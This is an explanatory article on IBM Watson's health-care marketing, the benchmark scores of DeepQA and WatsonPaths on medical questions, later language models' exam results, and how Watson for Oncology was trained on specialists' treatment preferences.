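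Other commercials reunited Watson with Ken Jennings and featured a girl called Annabelle. She is about to turn seven and looks forward to cake, which she could not eat the year before because she had cancer. According to IBM's caption, quoted by 8Asians, Watson was helping doctors find treatments "to outthink cancer, one patient at a time". Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic physician featured in IBM Watson ad* describes a commercial in which a real doctor, Andrea Sikon, talks to Watson to prepare for seeing a patient. Watson tells her it has compared the patient's laboratory results with notes on earlier treatment and checked medical journals.

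At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse used Watson for Oncology by spending about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details and then clicking a button marked "Ask Watson", not by talking to it. Reporters from STAT, a health news site, watched this in 2017 for an investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

IBM's advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, explained in an award entry, Effie (2017), why it gave Watson a personality. It wrote that one in three people thought AI could end the human race, so it had spent five years building a friendlier image of AI to get businesses to buy Watson. In its entry for the Cannes Lions (2016) advertising prize, the agency wrote that cognitive systems have "human" characteristics and can "understand, reason, and learn". It also reported that 77 percent of the decision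 makers who saw the commercials wanted to contact IBM. The agency had an incentive to pick flattering numbers, but the entries are good evidence of what it was trying to do.

### *60 Minutes* and the sales pitch

On 9 October 2016 the CBS program *60 Minutes* aired a long report on AI. John Kelly, who ran IBM's research laboratories and its AI business, recalled the *Jeopardy!* match and told the interviewer, Charlie Rose, that the machine had "learned ever since". Five years later, he said, "we're in cancer now". CBS News itself made bolder claims, telling viewers that Watson had "gone through medical school" and was doing its residency at the University of North Carolina. The program also gave impressive figures for the genomics product. In the same interview, Kelly said the technology was at only "a few percent of its potential" (quoted in a preview by BroadwayWorld, 2016), which may sound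 modest but also promises a great deal.

An IBM sales representative said that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. STAT quoted the remark in 2017 and found that the product did not create new knowledge. IBM's own people partly confirmed this. Andrew Norden, who had just left his post as a deputy health chief at IBM, described more automated recommendations as a goal for when "Watson gets smarter", and executives acknowledged that they needed more data on real patients before the system could suggest cutting-edge treatments.

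### What did "cognitive computing" mean?

IBM gave its fullest public definition of cognitive systems on 6 October 2015, the day after the Dylan commercial. In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, a post on IBM's blog, Hamm (2015) wrote that these systems take in large amounts of varied data, reason over it, learn from their interactions and interact with people more naturally. He presented them as the third era of computing, after tabulating machines and programmable computers. He said they would help people think better, not think for them, and that the idea was broader than artificial intelligence.

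Fortune (2015) called the phrase "another term for artificial intelligence". IBM used it in roughly that sense when talking about Watson, but its definition was broader. In announcing a consulting business with more than 2,000 staff on the same day, IBM (2015) included advances in analytics, natural language processing and machine learning. IBM already sold analytics, the statistical study of business data, to many companies. The definition was loose enough that IBM could call much of its existing business cognitive without changing the software.

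IBM used the Watson name just as loosely. Hamm wrote that the original Watson was one application using five core technologies and that by 2015 Watson consisted of 28 services, each "a different mode of thinking". One of them was visual recognition. The Jeopardy! system could not process images, so its victory was no evidence of how well IBM's software recognized them. But a customer who had watched the match, or the commercial with Jennings, could easily think it was. IBM encouraged the connection when Hamm wrote that the computer from the quiz show was "now in our cloud" and when Kelly described it as having learned ever since. But doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had to train the cancer adviser for each type of cancer.

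From the start, IBM used Watson's success on Jeopardy! to promote its health-care technology. In a 2011 health-care brochure, IBM offered hospitals "the same kind of system and analytics capabilities" that powered Watson and said that the experts who built it were available. The preceding passage described a Canadian research project that looked for early signs of infection in data from newborn babies. Success at answering quiz clues is poor evidence that a system can monitor babies' data well.

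The brand also made the technology sound more like a finished product than it was. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, reported that IBM's account of Watson attracted some large companies, which then discovered a set of technologies that needed assembling at their own site and data they would have had to prepare. A linguist told a similar story on Language Log. An IBM sales representative who specialized in autism tried to sell the linguist Watson for analyzing recordings of diagnostic interviews. The linguist had already tested IBM's speech software on such recordings and found that, like all other software at the time, it could not tell who was speaking. The salesperson had a well-rehearsed account of Watson's abilities but no plausible explanation of how they would help.

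### Which claims did IBM state, and which did it suggest?

The table sorts the main claims into three kinds: reading text, exercising medical judgment and having something like general intelligence.

| Date | Speaker and medium | Claim | Kind | Stated or suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | IBM demonstration | Moves from symptoms to Lyme disease | Medical judgment | Suggested |
| June 2012 | Martin Kohn, hospital talk | Could "read and understand" 200 million pages in three seconds | Reading | Stated |
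| February 2013 | IBM and partners, press release | Will help identify treatment options for cancer patients | Medical judgment | Stated as an expectation |
| February and October 2013 | IBM and partners, press releases | Processes information "similar to the way people think" | General intelligence | Stated |
| January 2014 | IBM, press release | Software and apps "that think" | General intelligence | Stated |
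| 2014 and 2015 | IBM demonstrations in New York | Solves difficult cases in seconds or minutes | Medical judgment | Suggested |
| May 2015 | IBM, press release on genomics | Cuts the interpretation of DNA data from weeks to minutes | Reading | Stated |
| October 2015 | Dylan commercial | Reads 800 million pages per second | Reading | Stated, by an actor's script |
| October 2015 | Dylan commercial | Can hold a conversation and write a song | General intelligence | Suggested |
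| 2015 | Annabelle commercial | Helps doctors find treatments | Medical judgment | Stated |
| 2015 | Annabelle commercial | Will "outthink cancer" | Medical judgment | Suggested |
| By September 2017 | IBM sales representative | Identifies "even new approaches" to cancer | Medical judgment | Stated |

IBM's claims about reading were the best supported, because the technology was good at processing text quickly. The genomics claim, which the New York Genome Center also published, was mostly a claim about reading, since much of the work was gathering relevant papers. IBM overreached by adding the word "understand". It put the word in quotation marks in the 2013 MD Anderson release. A later standard description of the company, which the American Cancer Society reproduced in a joint announcement, used the word without them, in the phrase "understands complex questions".

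IBM was most cautious in its claims about Watson's medical judgment and least cautious in its claims about Watson's ability to think, even though a machine that thought as people do would be a far greater achievement than a cancer adviser. This is probably because a hospital can check whether a treatment adviser works, while there is no agreed test for whether software thinks. IBM therefore risked little by making the larger claim, and customers had to work out what it implied for medicine.

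### Did IBM promise to cure cancer?

IBM does not appear to have explicitly promised that Watson would cure cancer. Its announcements offered help to doctors, and even Hamm, in an excited post about a new era of computing, described the first target as "helping clinicians fight cancer". The most ambitious sentence came from the release with MD Anderson, which said the hospital was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer", a goal the hospital's program already had.

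Reporters shortened the sentence in the release. Miliard's *Watson joins the fight against cancer* stayed fairly close to it, saying that MD Anderson would deploy Watson "to help eradicate cancer". The Texas Tribune (2013) said Watson had "a new problem to solve: cancer". By August 2018, the headline of KFF Health News' *Six Years And Billions Of Dollars Later* (2018) described the withering dream of Watson "being able to cure cancer". The *Wall Street Journal* article that the KFF piece summarized opened with the question of whether Watson could cure cancer, and said IBM had asked that question soon after the Jeopardy! match.

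IBM shares the blame with headline writers for the hope that Watson would cure cancer. In September 2016, Fortune's research and marketing arm published *Will Cognitive Computing Cure Cancer?*, a white paper made in collaboration with IBM Watson Health. Its summary more soberly described cognitive computing as a tool for "penetrating complexity and clarifying choices", but far more people see a title than read a white paper. Ann Rubin, the IBM vice president in charge of the commercials, had also told Adweek that companies could "outthink cancer, outthink risk, outthink doubt" if they embraced the idea. IBM paid for advertising that suggested a cure but did not promise one itself, so it is fair to criticize the company for encouraging that hope but wrong to quote it as having guaranteed a cure.

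### The warnings at the time

David Ferrucci, who had led the work on the Jeopardy! system, warned people inside IBM to be careful what they promised. According to Lohr, he explained that the team had engineered the system to spot word patterns and predict the answers to quiz clues. It was not ready to answer whatever question a business might have, and it might well fail a second-grade reading test. The business side was unhappy. "It wasn't the marketing message," Ferrucci recalled. Ferrucci gave this account a decade later, when the warning looked wise, but it fits what he said publicly in 2011 about how much harder it would be for a machine to work out new explanations.

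Other IBM scientists put limits on the claims without contradicting them. Boloker's (2011) slides for a software conference showed the human as the "decision maker", who considers the machine's answer and its evidence. Kohn told the Minneapolis audience that Watson would not make decisions for them. Rob High, Watson's chief technology officer, wrote *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* for Scientific American with Jho Low, whose foundation was helping to pay for the MD Anderson project. They wrote that Watson "does not dictate treatment", but also that it extracted meaning by a process that "parallels that of the human brain".

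These cautions all concern who has the final say, and they are true and important, but a doctor who keeps the final say still needs to know how often the advice is right. After several dealings with IBM, the linguist on Language Log concluded that most of its researchers knew what the technology could and could not do, while managers wanted to make money from the quiz win without really understanding the technology.

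Roger Schank, who had spent decades trying to make computers understand language, harshly criticized IBM's advertising. He had founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984, so IBM's use of the word "cognitive" annoyed him. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2015), he called Watson a fraud. He granted that it might be useful for processing words but objected to IBM's claim that it could "understand, reason and learn". He argued that reasoning requires goals, plans for reaching them, a grasp of what other people believe, and past experience.

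Schank used the Dylan commercial as his main example. He wrote that anyone who remembered the 1960s would describe Dylan as a protest singer, not as a man whose theme was that love fades. A computer that counts words would miss this, because "The Times They Are a-Changin'" never mentions civil rights or Vietnam. The listener has to know what was happening when Dylan wrote it. Ogilvy, the commercial's agency, reported as a surprising discovery that Dylan's persona had grown more rebellious with age. This gives Schank some support, since an analysis of the lyrics might well produce that result if it missed what the early songs were about.

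Schank returned to the subject in *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2016), about a commercial in which Watson, appearing with a teacher, offers to tailor a curriculum to each child by "cross referencing aptitude, development, and geography". Schank replied that a good curriculum depends on knowing what pupils find hard and what interests them. He thought Watson could probably give more math problems to a child who had got some wrong, but that this takes no intelligence.

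Schank was unfair to the engineering, because the Jeopardy! system did more than count words, as its handling of the clue about Nixon's pardon shows. He also had a stake in the argument, since he championed a rival approach to AI. Neither affects his central point, which is that a system can choose the right name by matching the grammar of two sentences and still know nothing about pardons. IBM's advertisements gave viewers no way to tell that kind of matching from understanding.

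When IBM launched the commercials, Rubin defended them by saying that people needed help to understand the new world of cognitive computing. She told Adweek that the campaign was more than advertising and expressed "a point of view that IBM has". When criticism of the hype grew in 2017, an IBM spokeswoman told Darrow that Watson had been trained on six types of cancer, with eight more to come that year, and that no serious person could conclude it was not making progress on important problems. In August 2018, Kelly responded to the *Wall Street Journal* on IBM's blog, writing that some reports "distort and ignore facts" when they suggested that IBM had not made enough progress in health care. *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (Healthcare Innovation, 2018) quotes him as acknowledging that the company had placed a big bet on the field. The 2017 and 2018 replies were about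 the products' progress, whereas Schank had asked whether "reason" and "understand" accurately described what the software did.

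## How well did the same technology answer medical questions?

IBM's researchers tested the quiz technology on medical questions and published the scores, which are a much better guide to its abilities than the commercials. The technology did fairly well on short factual questions. On questions that described a patient and offered about five possible answers, the best version chose correctly slightly under half the time.

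Ferrucci's team first tested whether DeepQA could answer anything other than *Jeopardy!* clues. They used questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations in which the US standards institute, NIST, gives research groups the same task and compares their results. In mid-2008, the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to adapt DeepQA. They took only a few weeks to fit in parts of two older programs that already did this kind of test, IBM's PIQUANT and Carnegie Mellon's OpenEphyra. They also retrained DeepQA's ranking on the conference's questions.

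DeepQA answered about 35 percent of the conference's questions correctly without these changes and more than 60 percent with them. Neither of the older programs had reached 50 percent. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010 with an improved DeepQA, adaptation raised its accuracy from 51 to 67 percent, nearly the same as its score on new *Jeopardy!* clues.

This was good evidence that the architecture could adapt quickly to a new set of questions, though Ferrucci and colleagues noted that it was only one experiment. It was weaker evidence about medicine, because the conference's questions also asked for short facts, so DeepQA had to handle new wording but not a new kind of task.

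### Three kinds of adaptation

Ferrucci and four co-authors described Watson's move to medicine in a 2013 paper, *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*, and divided the work into content, training and functional adaptation. A physician who had helped train Watson explained all three in slides that NIST published.

Content adaptation meant giving the system medical texts to search. The team used a textbook and a study guide from the American College of Physicians, the college's collection of guidelines and evidence summaries, and the *Merck Manual*, a standard reference on diagnosis and treatment. A program marked the medical terms in these texts using a large dictionary from the National Library of Medicine. The team had to balance reliability against recency, since a textbook is usually more trustworthy than a new paper but more likely to be out of date. The physician compared this stage to a medical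 student's book learning and thought it would not be enough, because book learning alone could produce a hypochondriac.

Training adaptation meant giving the system medical questions with known answers, so that it could learn new weights for its scorers. A scorer based on how often a name appears in the news, for example, might help with a quiz clue but mislead the system about a rare disease.

Functional adaptation meant writing new programs to analyze medical questions, find candidate answers and judge the evidence. Martin Kohn of IBM gave examples in a slide presentation, *Clinical Decision Support* (2012). The team could rework the scorers that compared places on a map so that they compared places on the body, such as when a patient's pain began in the fingertips and moved up the arm. The scorers for dates could help with the order of symptoms. Kohn thought the system would need new software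 to match a patient's everyday words to medical terms.

### Doctor's Dilemma

The training questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest like *Jeopardy!* that the American College of Physicians runs every year for doctors in training. In one question, contestants must name the gene (APC) whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease. In another, they must name the condition in which a gallstone stuck in one duct squeezes the bile duct beside it (Mirizzi's syndrome). Most people would find these factoid questions hard to answer but easy to look up.

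The researchers trained the system on 5,000 of these questions and tested it on 188 others. They reported that recall at 10, the share of questions with the right answer among the system's top ten, was 49 percent (about 92 questions) for the unadapted system and 77 percent (about 145) after all three kinds of adaptation.

Recall at 10 is a generous measure, because a correct answer counts as much in tenth place as in first. That makes some sense for a tool that shows a doctor several possibilities, but the doctor still has to find the right one among nine wrong ones. The 77 percent is also not comparable to the system's scores on *Jeopardy!*, where only its first answer counted.

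William Hersh, a specialist in medical information retrieval at Oregon Health & Science University, reviewed the test on his blog, Informatics Professor, in *What is a Thinking Informatician to Think of IBM's Watson?* (2013). He was glad to see it, since most of what he had read about Watson was news stories and press releases. But the researchers had not compared Watson with any other search tool. When Hersh typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the right answer came up at the top each time. Examples chosen as illustrations are probably easier than average, so Google might not have matched Watson on all 188 questions, but the result shows that the paper needed the comparison. Hersh also objected that the researchers had published none of the test questions, and that no doctor had used the system to make a decision.

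### From a clue to a patient

A question that lists symptoms can still be a factoid question, like the quiz clue about narcolepsy. One of Kohn's slides shows a question about which condition has a red eye, pain, inflammation, blurred vision, floating spots and sensitivity to light. Watson's top answer is uveitis, with 91 percent confidence. A textbook entry on uveitis would list much the same symptoms.

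Most descriptions of patients are harder to match. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and gradually failing kidneys. Her blood contains 9 grams of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per deciliter, and her red blood cells have a normal size and color under the microscope. The task is to identify the problem.

They called this a scenario-based question because answering it requires combining several facts about a described case. The answer here is a shortage of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, but no document is likely to give that answer for a woman with these particular results. To see how people solve such questions, the researchers asked medical experts to explain their reasoning. Many of them drew a graph that linked the patient's signs and symptoms to likely causes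 and then to a conclusion.

In the graph for this woman, the low hemoglobin leads to the conclusion that she has anemia. Her red blood cells look normal, which narrows it to normocytic anemia. Separately, the kidneys produce erythropoietin, so her kidney failure puts her at risk of a deficiency. Erythropoietin deficiency is a known cause of normocytic anemia, which links the two lines of reasoning. Her diabetes comes first in the description but isn't in the graph. It may well be why her kidneys are failing, but it isn't needed to explain the anemia.

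Each link in the graph rests on a textbook fact, such as where the body makes erythropoietin. IBM's researchers realized that they could use Watson to find the links. Their new system, WatsonPaths, would split the case into small factoid questions, put them to Watson and connect the answers. Kohn had raised the same problem in 2012, with a patient whose urinary infection explained her fever but did not directly explain her thirst. He suggested that the software might have to discover that the fever could cause the thirst.

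### How WatsonPaths built a graph

WatsonPaths first picked out the relevant facts in the description. It had to convert "9 g/dL" to "low hemoglobin" by checking the normal range, and to recognize when a symptom was described as absent. Medical students marked up sample cases to train the software. On new cases from exam-preparation material, it found 65 percent of the relevant items (its recall), and 71 percent of the items it extracted were correct (its precision). In a description with 20 relevant items, it would typically find 13 and add about five wrong ones.

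Missing an item is a serious weakness in the first step, because that item may be the one that rules out a disease. The paragraphs were also clean text that professional writers had prepared for students, which is much easier to read than doctors' notes.

WatsonPaths then sent Watson questions about the facts it had found. Another of the researchers' examples describes a 63-year-old man with a tremor at rest, an unexpressive face and difficulty walking, and the question is which part of his nervous system is affected. WatsonPaths queried Watson for the disease that causes these symptoms, and the answers included Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. It also worked backward from the multiple-choice options. For the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, it queried Watson for the disease most likely to affect that region, and Parkinson's disease came up again. Parkinson's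 disease therefore connected the symptoms to the substantia nigra, the correct option.

Next, a program that the researchers called the belief engine calculated how likely each conclusion was. Suppose the tremor points to Parkinson's disease with a strength of 0.8 and the difficulty walking points to it with a strength of 0.4. The program treated these as independent reasons to believe in the disease, so it multiplied together the chances that each reason fails:

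confidence in Parkinson's disease = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88

If a link of strength 0.9 led from Parkinson's disease to one of the options, that option would get 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79. The real calculation was more complicated because the graphs contained loops and the researchers combined several such methods.

The strengths came mostly from Watson's confidence in its answers, which caused a problem. In an example from Lally and colleagues, Watson could correctly assign high confidence to fever as a finding in Lyme disease, but fever alone is weak evidence that a patient has Lyme disease, because so many other illnesses cause it. To avoid this mistake, the researchers wrote a version that reasoned from diseases to symptoms, but it did not measurably improve the results.

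WatsonPaths also lacked suitable training questions. To learn how far to trust Watson's answers to the small questions, its developers fell back on 1,039 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, each with a single best answer. But WatsonPaths needed to ask questions with many correct answers, such as what causes high blood pressure.

### The exam questions

For the main test, the researchers used commercial practice questions for medical exams, leaving out any that depended on an image. Each question described a patient and offered about five answers. They had 2,190 questions and reserved 500, which the system had never seen, for the final test. Guessing would get 19.8 percent of these right.

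The paper compares WatsonPaths with two other methods. One was a simple search, which looked up each sentence of the question in the medical texts, collected 100 passages and chose the option that appeared most often. The other was the medical version of Watson, which treated the whole description as one long clue. Annotators classed 156 of the 500 questions as diagnosis questions, which ask what disease the patient has. The last column is calculated from the other two and covers the remaining questions, such as those about the best treatment or the organism behind an infection.

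| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions | Other 344 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 26% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% | 37% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 41% |

WatsonPaths got 30 more questions right than Watson, an improvement too large to put down to chance. Lally and colleagues found that Watson did well when one phrase in a short question was strongly associated with the right diagnosis. WatsonPaths did better when another fact ruled out the obvious diagnosis, or when the obvious diagnosis left a symptom unexplained. It also coped better with irrelevant details, which are common in real medical records and tended to lower Watson's score for the right answer.

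Watson answered 42 percent of the medical questions correctly, even though they were multiple choice. The simple search scored about 11 points lower. In *Jeopardy!* tests, Watson answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 unseen clues correctly, according to *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013).

The last column is the most relevant to Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments, not diagnoses. Only some of the questions in that group were about treatment, and Watson for Oncology had its own training, so the 41 percent does not directly measure its quality. But it suggests that DeepQA was worse at working out what to do for a patient than at naming the disease.

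The researchers acknowledged that the system knew exactly one option was right and could use that fact, whereas a doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses first. They had designed that step for WatsonPaths, but the tested system didn't include it. They expected their biggest gains to come from improving Watson's answers to the small questions.

The researchers also planned a version in which a person would work alongside the software, correcting its facts and judging its evidence. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2014), the earlier report on the project, described trying this with the Cleveland Clinic's medical school, where students learn by working through cases in groups. The complete graph for the man with the tremor had 333 points and 444 links, so the software had to cut it down before a student could use it. The researchers hoped to measure in a later pilot whether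 students learned anything.

### The scores beside the publicity

IBM issued that earlier report, with the same scores for Watson and WatsonPaths, on 17 September 2014. A month later it opened its New York headquarters, where visitors could see the diagnosis demonstrations. Candidates need roughly 60 percent to pass the US medical licensing exam, so if the practice questions were about as hard as the real ones, WatsonPaths would have failed overall, though its score on the diagnosis questions alone would have been high enough to pass.

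The researchers gave no score for human test-takers on the same 500 questions, so the system's score can't be compared exactly with a student's. IBM also did all the testing itself. Lally and colleagues cited a review of 162 decision-support systems, which found that systems were more likely to succeed in trials run by their own developers. They also described an earlier program, built in Leeds in England for patients with abdominal pain, that did about as well as experienced doctors at the hospital where it was developed but failed to adapt to other hospitals. IBM's researchers reduced some of these problems by using questions the system had never seen, but they were still testing it on a practice exam rather than in a clinic.

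Some people at IBM described the technology in ways consistent with its scores. Kohn's slides included the line "Watson does not make a diagnosis". Mike Barborak, one of the engineers behind WatsonPaths, discussed the Jeopardy! system in a 2015 IEEE Spectrum article, *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. He said that asking it what was wrong with a patient, given hundreds of pages of medical records, "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". The magazine called WatsonPaths the closest thing so far to the "Dr. Watson" that people had imagined, and reported that the revolution they had predicted had not yet happened.

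The scores were published in technical papers that few patients or hospital managers would read. Hersh returned to the subject in a post on Informatics Professor (2016). By then he knew of some conference abstracts, but he had yet to see Watson make a major contribution to diagnosing or treating cancer. He wanted claims about its value to clinicians to face the same scientific scrutiny as the treatments themselves.

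### Language models on medical exams

Large language models have since overtaken WatsonPaths, which scored 48 percent. They learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word, and can answer a question in a single step, without a search or a graph. Google's Med-PaLM was the first to beat a passing score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025). An early version of that paper, *Towards Expert-Level* (2023), reported that Med-PaLM's successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a standard collection of such questions.

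By 2026 general-purpose models had passed that without any special medical version. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Google's Gemini got 97.4 percent of licensing exam questions right. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude also did better than two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence (89.6 percent) and UpToDate (88.4 percent). IBM used different questions, and MedQA's usual version offers four options instead of about five, so guessing works slightly better, but that effect is small compared with a gap of almost 50 points.

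Scores were lower on open-ended medical conversations, which are closer to what patients and doctors would ask. GPT scored 88.0 percent, Gemini 79.3 and Claude 77.0, while the two specialized products scored just over 60.

Current models share one of Watson's difficulties, though they are much more capable. In a 2026 interview with Medical Economics, a researcher who had tested 21 models said they did well at naming the final diagnosis but far worse at listing the possible diagnoses. Models had improved little at listing diagnoses since the researcher's team first used the same questions in February 2023. The researcher said this was because "they still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can".

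## Where did Watson for Oncology get its recommendations?

Watson for Oncology got its recommendations from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. They marked the treatments they preferred for different kinds of patients, and the software applied those preferences to new patients. It also searched a large library of medical texts, but only to find articles to accompany the recommendations.

The fullest account is Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz's investigation for STAT, published in September 2017. Scientific American's copy gives the year as 2016, which must be a misprint, because Healthcare Innovation's *IBM Watson's Shortcomings Investigated in STAT Report* (2017) covered the investigation as news on 7 September 2017.

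### One patient in Florida

Jupiter Medical Center in Florida was one of two American hospitals that had adopted the product. On the morning the reporters described, its cancer doctors were discussing a 73-year-old with lung cancer. Jean Thompson, the nurse who typed in patients' details and clicked "Ask Watson", had the results ready. Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the doctors had already chosen. Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, later told the reporters that the articles Watson supplied had made him more confident in the choice, but that Watson had told him nothing he didn't already know.

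The amount of typing depended on the cancer. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) tested the product in the Netherlands on colon cancer after surgery. It needed at least 13 facts about each patient, including how active the patient was and whether there was cancer at the edges of the removed tissue. The first case took them ten minutes to enter, but after twenty cases they needed about a minute and a half. The advice came back within seconds.

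The software sorted treatments into three colors. According to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a Chinese paper on a later version, green marked recommended treatments with strong evidence behind them. Orange, which some users called amber or yellow, marked alternatives a doctor might reasonably choose. Red marked treatments that had strong evidence against them or that something about the patient ruled out. For each option, the doctor could also open published articles and drug information.

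Watson for Oncology gave no advice for some patients. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* lists examples from the manual for lung cancer, such as patients whose tumors carried a known driver mutation and had grown despite treatment. Giving no advice is better than giving poor advice, but a doctor might particularly want a second opinion in these cases.

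The Jeopardy! system's great strength was reading ordinary prose, but in many hospitals a nurse read the patient records for Watson for Oncology. IBM told STAT that the product could extract a lot of text from the records, though a clinician had to check it. Connecting the product to a hospital's records system was expensive, and hospitals that didn't connect it had to type everything in. Six doctors from Memorial Sloan Kettering's regional clinics had complained about manual entry when they tried a pilot version in 2014. Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein reported that the doctors found some of the roughly 20 items they had to enter irrelevant and wanted the software to import data the hospital already held. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

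### How the doctors trained it

The hospital and IBM originally planned to use much more data, by combining Watson's ability to process language with a database called Darwin. In 2012 Pat Skarulis, the hospital's chief information officer, said Darwin held more than 20 years of records on 1.2 million patients and embodied "the thinking patterns of all our experts", according to InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School*.

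Andrew Seidman, an oncologist and one of the lead trainers, described the training at a breast cancer conference in September 2017. For every case, the hospital's doctors and the software each marked the possible treatments green, yellow or red, and the team then compared the marks. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*, disagreements between yellow and green were the most common. The team dreaded red-green disagreements, where one side recommended a treatment that the other advised against. Seidman estimated that a doctor had to spend five to seven minutes per case giving the software the information it needed.

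In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, several of them from IBM, call these training cases the system's "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the answers a program learns to treat as correct. The breast cancer module also had a list of 270 patient characteristics that experts had judged relevant to treatment, such as other illnesses, genetic results and earlier drugs.

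In an invented example, the doctors mark a certain drug green for a dozen patients with healthy kidneys and red for several whose kidneys are failing. The software can learn from this that poor kidney function counts against the drug. It can then mark the drug red for a new patient with failing kidneys whom none of the doctors has seen, so it does more than look up stored answers. Seidman said the trainers sometimes looked at a disagreement and decided that Watson had been right.

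The Jeopardy! system had also learned from marked answers, but those were marked right or wrong, while the cancer product's marks recorded what a few specialists would do. Hospital records don't show which past decisions were right, and relying on specialists was one way around that problem, but it made their opinion the standard for everybody who used the product.

IBM sometimes described the ranking differently. In a caption it supplied for The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, it said the software ranked treatments by the level of supporting evidence "curated by" Memorial Sloan Kettering. Many readers would take this to mean that the published research decided the order. The other evidence mostly supports STAT's account. STAT's reporters watched a training session, and the hospital's doctors largely confirmed their account. *Leveraging artificial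 intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, likewise calls the product a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning. Its knowledge came mainly from the hospital's expertise and from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centers.

STAT compared the product to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is right that the judgment came from people, about two dozen doctors at one New York hospital. But it is a bit unfair, because the software applied its training to new patients without a doctor answering each request.

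### A training session on bladder cancer

The reporters sat in on a session in Manhattan where the hospital's doctors were training the software to recommend treatments for bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three oncologists, who specialized in surgery, radiation and drugs.

Within minutes they reached the difficult question of what to recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that the operation seldom cured such patients and that in his experience it was not associated with longer survival. The other option was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation.

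Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this the hard part. "And you don't know if something should be in green without evidence," she said, adding that not every decision had a randomized trial behind it. The doctors still had to choose a color, so they worked through one scenario after another. Good evidence settled some of them, but many others were uncertain or depended on what the patient wanted.

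Tumor boards also routinely have to use their judgment when trials don't settle a question, but they can explain that a decision was close. Watson's green label looked the same to a doctor in Florida whether it rested on several large trials or on the opinion of three people in New York. The accompanying articles might have helped a careful doctor tell the difference, if the doctor had time to read them.

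### What the training left out

The training did not use patients' outcomes, such as whether they lived or died, or whether they survived longer than similar patients on other drugs. According to Scientific American, later bladder cancer sessions were to include real cases from the hospital, but only to reinforce the doctors' preferences by repetition.

Learning from doctors' preferences limited what the product could discover. If the hospital's doctors preferred one drug but patients elsewhere lived longer on another, the software would keep recommending the first drug until the doctors changed their minds.

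Basing the recommendations on patient outcomes would not have been simple. Doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to patients strong enough to bear them, so those patients may live longer whatever the drug does. A program that only compared survival rates could mistake the effect of the patients' better health for an effect of the drug. Separating the two requires records on a great many patients or a randomized trial.

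The trainers knew that they still had to connect Watson's treatment choices with outcomes. Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists* (2017), which covered the same talk by Seidman, lists this among the team's remaining tasks, along with surgery and radiation, because the product had so far concentrated on drugs.

### Seven cancers in nearly six years

By September 2017, after nearly six years of work, the team had trained Watson for Oncology on seven types of cancer, which BioWorld listed as breast, lung, colorectal, cervical, ovarian, gastric and prostate. IBM expected to reach twelve by the end of the year and said these would cover 80 percent of the world's cancer cases.

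John Kelly of IBM told The ASCO Post in 2017 that training Watson on a new cancer had once taken six to nine months and now took about 30 days. The same year, STAT described the bladder cancer training as taking months. Kelly may have been counting only part of the work, such as the time after the doctors had agreed on their answers.

Keeping the product current was also slow. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT. A presentation at a cancer conference had recently changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer (cancer that had spread) in one week. Kris said updating Watson meant adding both the new literature and new cases.

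This was a disappointment because keeping up with research had been one of the main reasons to want Watson. Keikes and colleagues explained that people normally have to rewrite decision-support software by hand when a guideline changes, which can take months or years, and that Watson seemed able to absorb new evidence automatically. In Watson for Oncology, a new article could enter the library quickly, but the recommendations didn't change until the doctors updated them. Two Chinese studies put the interval between updates at one to two months, which is respectable for medical software but much slower than the commercials suggested, in which Watson read millions of pages a second.

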